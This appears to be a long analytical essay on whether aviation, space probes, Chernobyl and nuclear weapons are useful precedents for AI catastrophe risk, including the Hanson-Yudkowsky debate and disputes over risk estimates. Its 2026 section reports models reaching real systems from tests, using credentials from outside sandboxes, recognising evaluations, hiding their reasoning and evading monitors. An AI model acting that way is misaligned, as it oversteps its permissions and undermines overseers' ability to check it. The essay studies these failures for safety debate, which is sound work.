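Airbus groups jets into four generations and reports that, from oldest to newest, their latest ten-year averages are 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. Crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground fell by 87 percent between the second generation and the third, which had better navigation displays and ground warnings. Airbus makes most of the newest jets, so it has an interest in crediting technology. Newer aircraft have also had better-trained crews and better airports, and the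 averages for the two oldest generations cover periods that ended decades ago. Even so, a fall of this size is hard to explain without the new equipment.

Countries still learn unevenly from air accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63 percent of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as international rules require. In Africa the share was 19 percent, and African airlines had about seven times the world's average accident rate over the past five years. Weak investigation is unlikely to be the only reason for that higher rate. But people learn little from a crash unless investigators have the money, skill and independence to study it.

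### LeCun's turbojet comparison

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long used aviation to argue that people can make AI safe. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that those who fear catastrophe imagine engineers turning on a superintelligent system without earlier trials. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it and hoping it doesn't blow up. Aircraft engineers instead tested and adjusted their designs for decades.

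LeCun expects AI to improve gradually in the same way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he predicts systems about as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, with engineers adding and correcting guardrails along the way. He doesn't think safety needs a separate effort, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He accepts that mistakes will happen, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes his prediction that small errors could injure people, as faults in cars and planes did, but would not kill everyone.

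TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, which killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 on the ground or in other aircraft. The industry survived all of these accidents and kept improving.

The same method would be far too dangerous if a single failure could destroy humanity. If each of the 645 fatal accidents had carried a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99^645, or about 0.15 percent. Even at one in 1,000 per accident, it would have been only about 52 percent. LeCun's comparison therefore holds only if AI failures will be limited in size or engineers will need very few of them. His opponents reject the idea that the failures will be limited,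 so the aviation record can't persuade them by itself.

The record also weakens his claim that safety needs no separate effort. That may be true of engines, but many aircraft with working engines have flown into mountains. Passengers are safer today partly because regulators required equipment whose only purpose was safety, and because independent investigators could publish findings that embarrassed manufacturers and airlines. Someone who takes the precedent seriously has reason to want similar institutions for AI.

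LeCun also concedes on the podcast that large language models are not controllable. He expects safety to come from a different design, in which a system must satisfy built-in objectives such as obeying people. That design was still a research project when he spoke, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 were developed from the language models he distrusts.

### Space probes and Chernobyl

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares instead point to space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch, and to the Chernobyl reactor, which failed faster than its operators could act.

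NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is an example of the first kind of failure. One piece of software gave the push from the probe's thrusters in pound-force seconds, and another read the numbers as newton-seconds, which are about 4.45 times smaller. A programmer could easily have corrected the mistake before launch, but it went uncorrected, and NASA lost the probe in September 1999 when it flew too close to Mars. Ten weeks later NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines in midair.

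Optimists can reply that NASA learned from these losses. All six landers and rovers it has since sent to the surface of Mars have arrived safely. Engineers couldn't repair the lost probes, but they could build new ones. The comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if the first serious failure of a very powerful AI would leave nobody able to try again, and the loss of a probe isn't evidence that it would.

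Engineers tested both space probes extensively, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce the arrival at Mars. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between testing an AI too weak to overpower people and relying on one that could.

Chernobyl is an example of speed. When an atom in a reactor splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before, then after *n* generations the power has changed by a factor of

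*k*^*n*.

In uranium fuel, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, typically of several seconds. As long as *k* stays below about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough for people and machines to respond. Above that level, the reaction can grow without them, so a small increase in *k* can make it too fast for anyone to control. If each generation lasts a thousandth of a second and the immediate neutrons alone multiply by 1.01 per generation, the power would grow about 21,000-fold in one second unless something stopped it.

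On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a safety test. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons, and had disabled some of the automatic protection. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, and their graphite sections at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. The reactor exploded within seconds. Engineers had noticed the graphite problem at another plant in 1983, but the Soviet nuclear industry had neither fixed the rods nor made sure operators understood the danger.

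People learned even from the Chernobyl disaster, though only after ignoring an earlier warning. After the accident, Soviet engineers altered the rods and the fuel in their other reactors of the same type. The three remaining reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last ran until 2000.

Applying Chernobyl to AI requires identifying an AI process comparable to the neutron chain reaction in a reactor. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Nobody knows whether that process has a threshold like the one in a reactor, and the need for chips, electricity and experiments could keep it slow. But an individual AI agent can take many actions before a person has read about the first, whether or not AI research as a whole is speeding up.

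### Countermeasures or no second chance

Koçak and colleagues compare separate interviews that LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI, and compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine.

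The comparison finds seven disagreements between them. Three would remain even if the two men settled all the others:

- whether AI will become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones
- whether the long record of successful countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance

According to this analysis, if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about how gradually AI will develop, they would also agree about whether turbojets or perpetual motion machines are the better comparison.

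On the third point, LeCun says that every advance in history has met with a countermeasure, a pattern he calls "a cat and mouse game". For example, if a hostile government builds a very persuasive AI, he expects each person's own AI assistant to block its messages as a spam filter would. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from mistakes in computer security but not from extinction.

Both groups could be right about the cases they have in mind. Countermeasures have usually followed new dangers, but often only after many deaths. Pilots got ground-proximity warnings after a series of crashes, and Britain took a century to ban asbestos. For AI, whether a countermeasure would appear before the first irreversible failure matters more than whether one would appear eventually. A list of past countermeasures is little help in judging this unless it also gives the delay in each case and the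 harm done in the meantime.

Yampolskiy's standard is also stricter than it needs to be. He says that permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. No airline could meet that standard either, yet flying is safe enough for almost everyone. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year. If it stays at that level for 1,000 years, a catastrophe is more likely than not, with a probability of 63 percent. If it instead halves every decade, as the risk of flying did, the total over all future time is only about

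10 × 0.1% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2%.

So an imperfect system can stay safe indefinitely if the risk keeps falling fast enough. But flying became safer largely because investigators could study real crashes. Nobody could study an extinction afterwards, so the lessons for preventing one would have to come from smaller failures with the same causes. It is more useful to ask whether AI will produce enough of these failures in time than whether anyone can prove it safe forever.

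### Nuclear weapons as a precedent for both sides

People have feared since 1945 that nuclear weapons could end civilization, and no country has used one in war since then. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats nuclear weapons as a technology that brought enormous risk but became governable through deterrence and treaties. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, more than half a century after most countries agreed not to build such weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But this progress may not last. The only remaining treaty limiting long-range American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026.

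People who fear AI catastrophe point to how close the world has come to nuclear war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships used small warning charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had put training data into the live system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm.

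People who trust the safeguards against nuclear war can point out that they worked every time, but skeptics can reply that they depended on two or three calm people. The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle this. If the chance of war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still have been 44 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 92 percent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, yet the chance of war over the next century is 63 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower. The anthropic shadow matters little here, since a nuclear war would probably have left survivors to observe it.

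Governments learned from some nuclear near misses. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communication line in 1963, after the Cuban crisis. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after two crashed with their weapons, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. These changes are probably the best precedent for what AI would require, because governments made a catastrophe less likely without first suffering one.

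Physicists also faced problems they had to solve correctly the first time. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, some of them considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it could not. In 1954 American scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to have a force of about six million tons of TNT. It had a force of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. If careful scientists could make that mistake with well-tested physics, developers have less reason to trust predictions about an AI they do not fully understand.

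#### What came before Hiroshima and after it

It is worrying that serious plans for international control of nuclear weapons came only after Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. One of them finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success in the 1930s when he tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. The most famous postwar plan, the Baruch Plan, would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons.

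People who fear catastrophe conclude that governments may do too little until they have seen the damage. Hatz notes that nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about AI that followed Hiroshima. A limited AI disaster might produce it, but nobody can count on the first one being limited. Optimists can point out that governments are already discussing controls on AI, even though it has done nothing comparable to Hiroshima.

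The two technologies differ in several ways that scholars in the review consider important:

- Nuclear weapons have a narrow military purpose, while AI has uses across the economy.
- Inspectors can look for uranium and large plants, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect.
- Governments ran the early nuclear programs, whereas private companies lead in AI.
- AI is changing faster, and experts disagree more about its dangers.

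Most of these differences weaken the optimists' use of the precedent. Nuclear treaties worked partly because a country can't build a bomb without rare materials. Some scholars want to control advanced computer chips in the same way, but chips give off no radiation to detect, and anyone who obtains a finished model may be able to run it without training another. The effect of AI's wide usefulness is less clear, because it makes a ban much less attractive but also gives millions of customers a reason to demand systems that work as intended.

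LeCun rejects the nuclear comparison because he expects new AI methods to spread too quickly for anyone to get far enough ahead to dominate. He points out that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, within three months. Makrehchi treats rapid spread as a problem because treaties take years to negotiate. Rapid spread could reduce the danger LeCun discusses, that one group gains too much power, while increasing the danger Makrehchi discusses, that too many people have a dangerous tool.

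There is also only one nuclear age. Hatz reports that scholars call this the *n* = 1 problem, and that history cannot show what would have happened under other choices. If an atomic bomb had been ready in 1935, or if Petrov had been off duty, people might now draw very different lessons. Hatz still finds it valuable to compare AI with nuclear weapons, because the comparison can warn against failed approaches and make bold proposals easier to discuss. The two technologies don't have to be much alike for these purposes, though they would for nuclear history to predict what happens with AI.

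### The cost of caution about reactors

Optimists add that fear of nuclear technology has itself done harm. By common estimates, coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation and had no detectable effect on public health. Yet American reactors finished in the following decade cost several times as much, adjusted for inflation, as those from around 1970, and utilities stopped ordering new ones. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal.

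Regulation was only one reason for the higher costs. Interest rates were high, utilities often chose a new design for each plant, and some projects had poor managers. But regulators also changed requirements during construction, which forced expensive redesigns. Some of the people who died from coal smoke would probably have lived if reactors had stayed cheap.

It is reasonable to worry that exaggerated fear could delay AI's benefits in the same way, but the comparison depends on the size of the worst accident. Engineers and economists can compare deaths from Chernobyl with deaths from coal because both numbers are finite and roughly known. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cause a million deaths through slower medical progress and other lost benefits. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than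 about 0.012 percentage points. That reduction is a tenth of the optimists' median estimate of the total risk and a tiny fraction of the concerned group's. A year's delay might not reduce the risk at all, though, and many optimists think it wouldn't.

Aviation is some evidence that an industry can grow under strict safety rules. Regulators approve aircraft designs, license pilots and can ground a whole fleet, yet airlines made more than 35 million jet flights in 2025.

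### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Makrehchi proposes a practical test of whether people can govern AI by familiar means. If audits, deliberate attempts to find faults, and incident reports reliably reduce harm, people probably can. If harm grows faster than oversight, the case for a break with the past becomes stronger. Events in 2026 provided the first serious evidence for such a test.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these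 cases. CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

To an optimist, this looks like the early history of flying with far fewer deaths. The failures were limited, the companies disclosed them, and later models did better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. These events fit well with the Mechanize founders' prediction of a long period in which AI sometimes resists control and people notice and fix the problem.

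People who fear catastrophe can accept all these facts. They too expect weaker systems to fail in ways that people survive, and they worry about what comes afterwards. They can add that the improvement was measured in tests that the model may have recognized as tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, which the Comet in the water tank could not do, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

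The same report found that frontier models, the most capable ones available, increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. This is troubling for anyone who relies on the aviation precedent, because crash investigators depend on flight recorders, and a model's written reasoning is the nearest thing AI has to one. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. LeCun predicted that better AI would also be more controllable. Judged by their written reasoning, the best systems have become harder to check as they have improved, although the sandbox tests suggest the opposite.

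Outside scrutiny has led to some repairs. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) described several ways an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring. It also reported that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Aviation learns from near misses in a similar way, but nobody can yet calculate whether AI is becoming safer at anything like the same rate. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, while AI companies do not publish a comparable count of how often their agents run without trouble.

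Two companies also slowed some of their work. One of them, OpenAI, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now has no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is probably fast enough for many failures, but the operators at Chernobyl had much less time, and an AI agent connected to other computers could do a great deal in 35 seconds.

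Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No particular accident prompted the delay, so optimists can take it as evidence that developers respond to danger before a disaster forces them to. The AI Futures Project, which fears a catastrophe, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

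Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and for how long. In 1954, by contrast, the British authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate, and de Havilland could not return the aircraft to passenger service until its engineers had found out why it broke apart and redesigned it.

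## The claim that AI is too different for any precedent

People on both sides have answered unwelcome precedents by pointing to a difference between the cases. The concerned say that an AI, unlike a Comet airliner in a water tank, may notice that it is being tested. Optimists say that people can restrict AI in a way that gorillas could not restrict people. Some go further and say that AI is so unlike anything before it that we can learn little from any past case. If so, the optimists' long record of harmless inventions counts for little, and so does the extinction of the mammoths, which the concerned cite. Anyone can call a case different, so we need to know when a difference is a good reason to set a precedent aside.

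### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again in person in 2011, according to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI rapidly improving itself.)

An early exchange contained most of the dispute. In *Friendliness Factors* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008), Hanson listed factors that would determine how far one competitor could pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he didn't see why it would give an AI a larger lead than a team of people with good tools.

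Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and bring almost unprecedented risk. They also agreed that long-term trends are only suggestive. They disagreed most over whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent.

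#### Extending a trend when its causes change

Yudkowsky thought the right way to make a prediction depends on how well people know the causes. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict how each part would behave. For homework and software projects, where the same causes operate each time, the record of similar cases is a better guide than a detailed plan. He thought both methods fail when something is new and the causes have changed. The best anyone can do then is reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence heavily favors one side, an approach he called the "weak inside view".

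His example was Moore's law, the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling every couple of years. In 2008 he did not object to extending the trend to 2015. But it was produced by human engineers working at the speed of human thought. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he expected progress to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much.

He expected self-improving AI to change the causes in a similar way. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $500 over 50 years. One who reinvests it at the same rate ends up with about $11,700. In Yudkowsky's notation, the process changes from

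*y* = *f*(*t*) to d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*),

so that growth depends on what has already accumulated. Human brains have stayed much the same while people built up science and technology, he argued, but an AI could rewrite the very thing that does the inventing. He expected such a process either to fizzle out or to explode, with only a narrow range in between.

A simple series shows why. If each improvement leads to *k* more of the same size, the total is

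1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5 the first improvement is merely doubled, and at 0.9 the total is ten times as large. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. But the series leaves out how long each round takes. If *k* is 1.05 and a round takes a month, improvements arrive about 80 percent faster after a year, which is quick but leaves people time to react. The range between fizzling and exploding may therefore be wider than Yudkowsky thought, especially if each round requires slow experiments or new chips.

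Hanson answered that growth had before opened new channels for growth. Whether self-improving AI is new or another example of something familiar depends on which features a person emphasizes.

#### Ideas already tested on other cases

Hanson disliked the contrast between surface likeness and deep causes. In his view, all reasoning picks out some features and ignores the rest, and the right features depend on the question. Texture and color, for example, matter to someone decorating a wall but may not matter to someone packing a toolbox. He relied on ideas about economic growth that thousands of researchers had tested over decades, whereas Yudkowsky relied on ideas about "optimization" that he had largely worked out himself.

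Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that the choice of category can settle the conclusion in advance, and that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word nearly does so. He contrasted predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates from past deaths with predicting it from what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Knowing the mechanism would support the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

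Hanson advised testing ideas on nearby cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying them to distant ones. For example, an astronomer who invents a new kind of matter to explain the empty regions of space should first look for it nearby. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This concession matters because the arrival of something smarter is the kind of event they were arguing about, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's ideas would have done better.

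Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the long series of growth modes stopped. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before, and called this "one or two bits" of surprise. The number of bits is −log₂ of the probability, so an event with a 1 percent chance carries about 6.6. Hanson's confidence in the pattern is modest for someone who has spent years defending it.

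Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which one person extended a trend, another reasoned from a change in its causes, and their predictions conflicted. There is a good one in economics. British records going back to 1861 showed that wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and in the 1960s some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps predicted that this would stop working once people came to expect the inflation. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together.

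Yudkowsky and Hanson could both claim this example. Friedman and Phelps were right to distrust a long record once its causes changed, as Yudkowsky would advise, but they reasoned from well-tested ideas about how workers and firms respond to prices, as Hanson would advise. Paul Ehrlich also trusted a causal argument over a trend when he predicted mass famine, but the trend continued. A causal argument deserves more trust when other evidence supports its parts. Biochemists had such evidence about hemlock, while the ideas of "intelligence" and "optimization" had much less support in 2008.

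In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is that they use untested concepts, and he recommends checking these concepts against many examples. A reader replied that learned and respected people had also approved the medicine of earlier centuries, which was mostly wrong, and that medicine improved through experiments, not through scholars' approval.

### "Outside view" as a way to end an argument

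By 2010 Yudkowsky was also complaining that people used the outside view to stop others from offering evidence. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he accepts that it sometimes makes sense to stop gathering arguments. In one experiment, for example, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have predicted this better by recalling when they finished the previous year than by adding detail to their plans.

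Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next growth jump as an exception. Yudkowsky thought it was a large step from that warning to ignoring arguments about how a self-improving AI would work. Hanson thought the complaint unfair, since he had continued to discuss Yudkowsky's arguments at length.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky accused Hanson of choosing precedents selectively. Hanson used past contacts between peoples as a guide to how aliens might treat us, and thought it reckless to assume that the aliens would be peaceful. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead extend the trend toward more peaceful contact, as he seemed to do when he predicted that AIs would trade with humans. There may be a good answer, but the question is a useful test of any argument from history.

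The opposite abuse, dismissing precedents by claiming that a case is too different, is just as easy. In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one character says that how long people sleep is a weaker guide to how long a cat sleeps than to how long another person does. Another asks what will stop every software manager from saying that the latest project is as unlike earlier ones as a cat is unlike a human. The first answers that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. This does little to help someone decide whether the people warning about AI are making the same mistake.

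In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo proposed giving up the phrase "outside view". It had originally meant predicting from a base rate, but he had since heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for bias, and finding an idea too weird. Experiments support the original method in some settings, and he thought people gave the other methods undeserved credit because they shared its name. He was willing to use all of them, but he wanted people to say which one they meant.

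Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, because people would just call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". He suggested treating an argument as only an analogy if the new case differs more from the old cases than the old cases differ from each other. Others thought the phrase did little harm as long as people said "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", since there is always more than one.

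Kokotajlo's proposal is useful even to people who keep using the phrase "the outside view". The growth record, the mammoths and the failed warnings all look like examples of it, but the growth record is a trend, the mammoths are an analogy, and only the failed warnings come close to a base rate. The claim that AI is different weakens each of them in a different way, because a trend fails if its cause changes and a base rate fails if the cases were never comparable.

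### The charge that nothing could count against the claim

Some critics think the case for danger depends mostly on the claim that AI is different. People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so perhaps they could control AI, but those who fear catastrophe answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, but a smarter system might. Companies have not fired their programmers to buy more computing power, which suggests that hardware limits AI progress, but a more advanced system might find a way around that limit.

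The critics object that this reply rests on a concept of intelligence rather than on observation. Nobody has built the system in question, so a person can assume it has whatever abilities the argument needs, including enough intelligence to overcome any obstacle. Evidence about today's AI can't refute these assumptions because they are about future AI. On this account, well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50% because no fact could change their estimates.

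The critics add that conceptual arguments of this kind have a poor record. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives to study, so predicting an unprecedented machine from first principles should be harder still. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought of his friends' debates about AI while reading a history of the Russian Revolution. The revolutionaries argued intensely over "the working class" versus "the people", but none of them raised dispersed knowledge, voluntary exchange or other ideas he considers far more important to economic development. People debating AI may likewise be asking the wrong questions.

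This is a serious objection to any argument in which the AI simply finds a way, but it is weaker as a general rule. Nobody has counted how often conceptual arguments about new technology succeed, so the claim that they usually fail rests on selected examples. The rule also treats these arguments as a reference class, which would include the correct calculation that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Patel's point applies to everyone, because if the debaters have missed the most important consideration, it could make the danger larger as easily as smaller.

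A defender of conceptual argument can also give history a limited role. On this view, the spread of electricity and the internet is a fairly good guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do all human mental work. The fact that electricity and the telephone never did that work is weak evidence about AI, because nobody could describe how they might do it, whereas AI already does parts of it. Someone who accepts this still has to admit that conceptual arguments can go badly wrong.

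#### The same charge against optimists

Optimists can protect their views from evidence too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis seems "almost tautological", or true by definition, to many readers. They say that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing release should change anyone's mind about it. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a scenario because they don't think such forecasts are meaningful. They also describe their view as partly a recommendation, which people could fail to follow.

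People who expect slow change have a reasonable defense. Their thesis is about how slowly abilities turn into effects on society, so a new ability isn't evidence against it, but a sudden change across many industries would be. Still, the idea of a bottleneck can become as flexible as the idea of intelligence. If AI overcomes one obstacle and the economy doesn't change, they can say there must be another obstacle, and if the economy does change, they can say the obstacle was weak. They therefore need to say in advance which obstacles they expect to last.

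Narayanan and Kapoor are developing a system to detect when AI agents cross the ability thresholds needed to transform particular fields. They say crossing these thresholds will put much more strain on their own claims about obstacles outside the technology. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

Fisher and Severini find a similar weakness in the work of Theodore Modis, who argues that technologies follow S-curves, rising fast and then leveling off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 percent. Modis had called the prediction only notional. But people who believe in S-curves can describe any rapid growth as the middle of one, and when growth passes the ceiling they predicted, they conclude only that the ceiling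 is higher.

### Whether any number is justified

If past cases are too different from AI and causal arguments are too speculative, perhaps nobody should put a number on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take roughly this position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting as research but don't think governments should rely on it, because a state that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so with more than a forecaster's hunch.

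They consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers, but they see no comparable set of cases for human extinction caused by AI. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as guides to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining records of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. They conclude that forecasts of AI extinction rest on judgment, and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

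Estimates differed widely in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

Some argue that a good track record would not settle whom to believe, because forecasts of common events reveal little about skill at forecasting rare ones. For example, one forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same except that they never go below 1 percent. If the two answered separate sets of ordinary questions, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, using the Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors.

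That number depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same 1,000 questions, all about events with less than a 1 percent chance, the better one would score higher roughly nine times in ten. Skill at forecasting rare events can therefore be measured when there are many of them, but there aren't 1,000 events like an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, although it doesn't show how large the effect is. They also point out that some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, and say that this encourages high answers. That argument is less convincing, because averaging can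 also produce an answer near the top of a forecaster's range. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million should answer about 0.5 percent, which is the correct average.

The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This shows that a person may assign a probability to catastrophe, but not that anyone else should adopt it. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends such estimates on more practical grounds. He argues that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and that they work well alongside scenarios. Forecasters who use vague words such as "possible" are hard to hold to account. But a record of predicting AI progress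 would not show how much a forecaster knows about extinction.

Uncertainty isn't automatically a reason to leave AI alone, either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some restrictions would make society less resilient and so increase the danger. They are comparing two risks, neither of which has a reference class. A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide whether to act, and either choice implies that the risk is above or below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a good reason not to treat 20 percent or 0.12 percent as a measurement, but the decision still depends just as much on judgment.

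### Who has the burden of proof

Fisher and Severini attribute the dispute to different views of historical change. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They leave aside whether the change would be good, so they put Andreessen and Yudkowsky on the same side.

They think three questions separate the camps: whether intelligence is possible outside biology and whether people could recognize it, how long a stretch of history to use for predictions, and whether new ideas will arrive faster than new bottlenecks. They doubt that science can settle any of these. On bottlenecks, they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, in which case researchers would have to double their effort over the same period to keep progress steady. A skeptic will conclude that progress is likely to slow, while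 a transformationalist will answer that AI could supply the extra effort.

The evidence fits their thesis fairly well. Optimists and concerned participants in the 2023 study gave nearly the same probability that very capable AI would arrive, and Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests' root disagreements were seldom about present facts. But science can still help answer the remaining questions. Researchers can measure whether AI makes research faster, and each year of results makes some views of history harder to defend.

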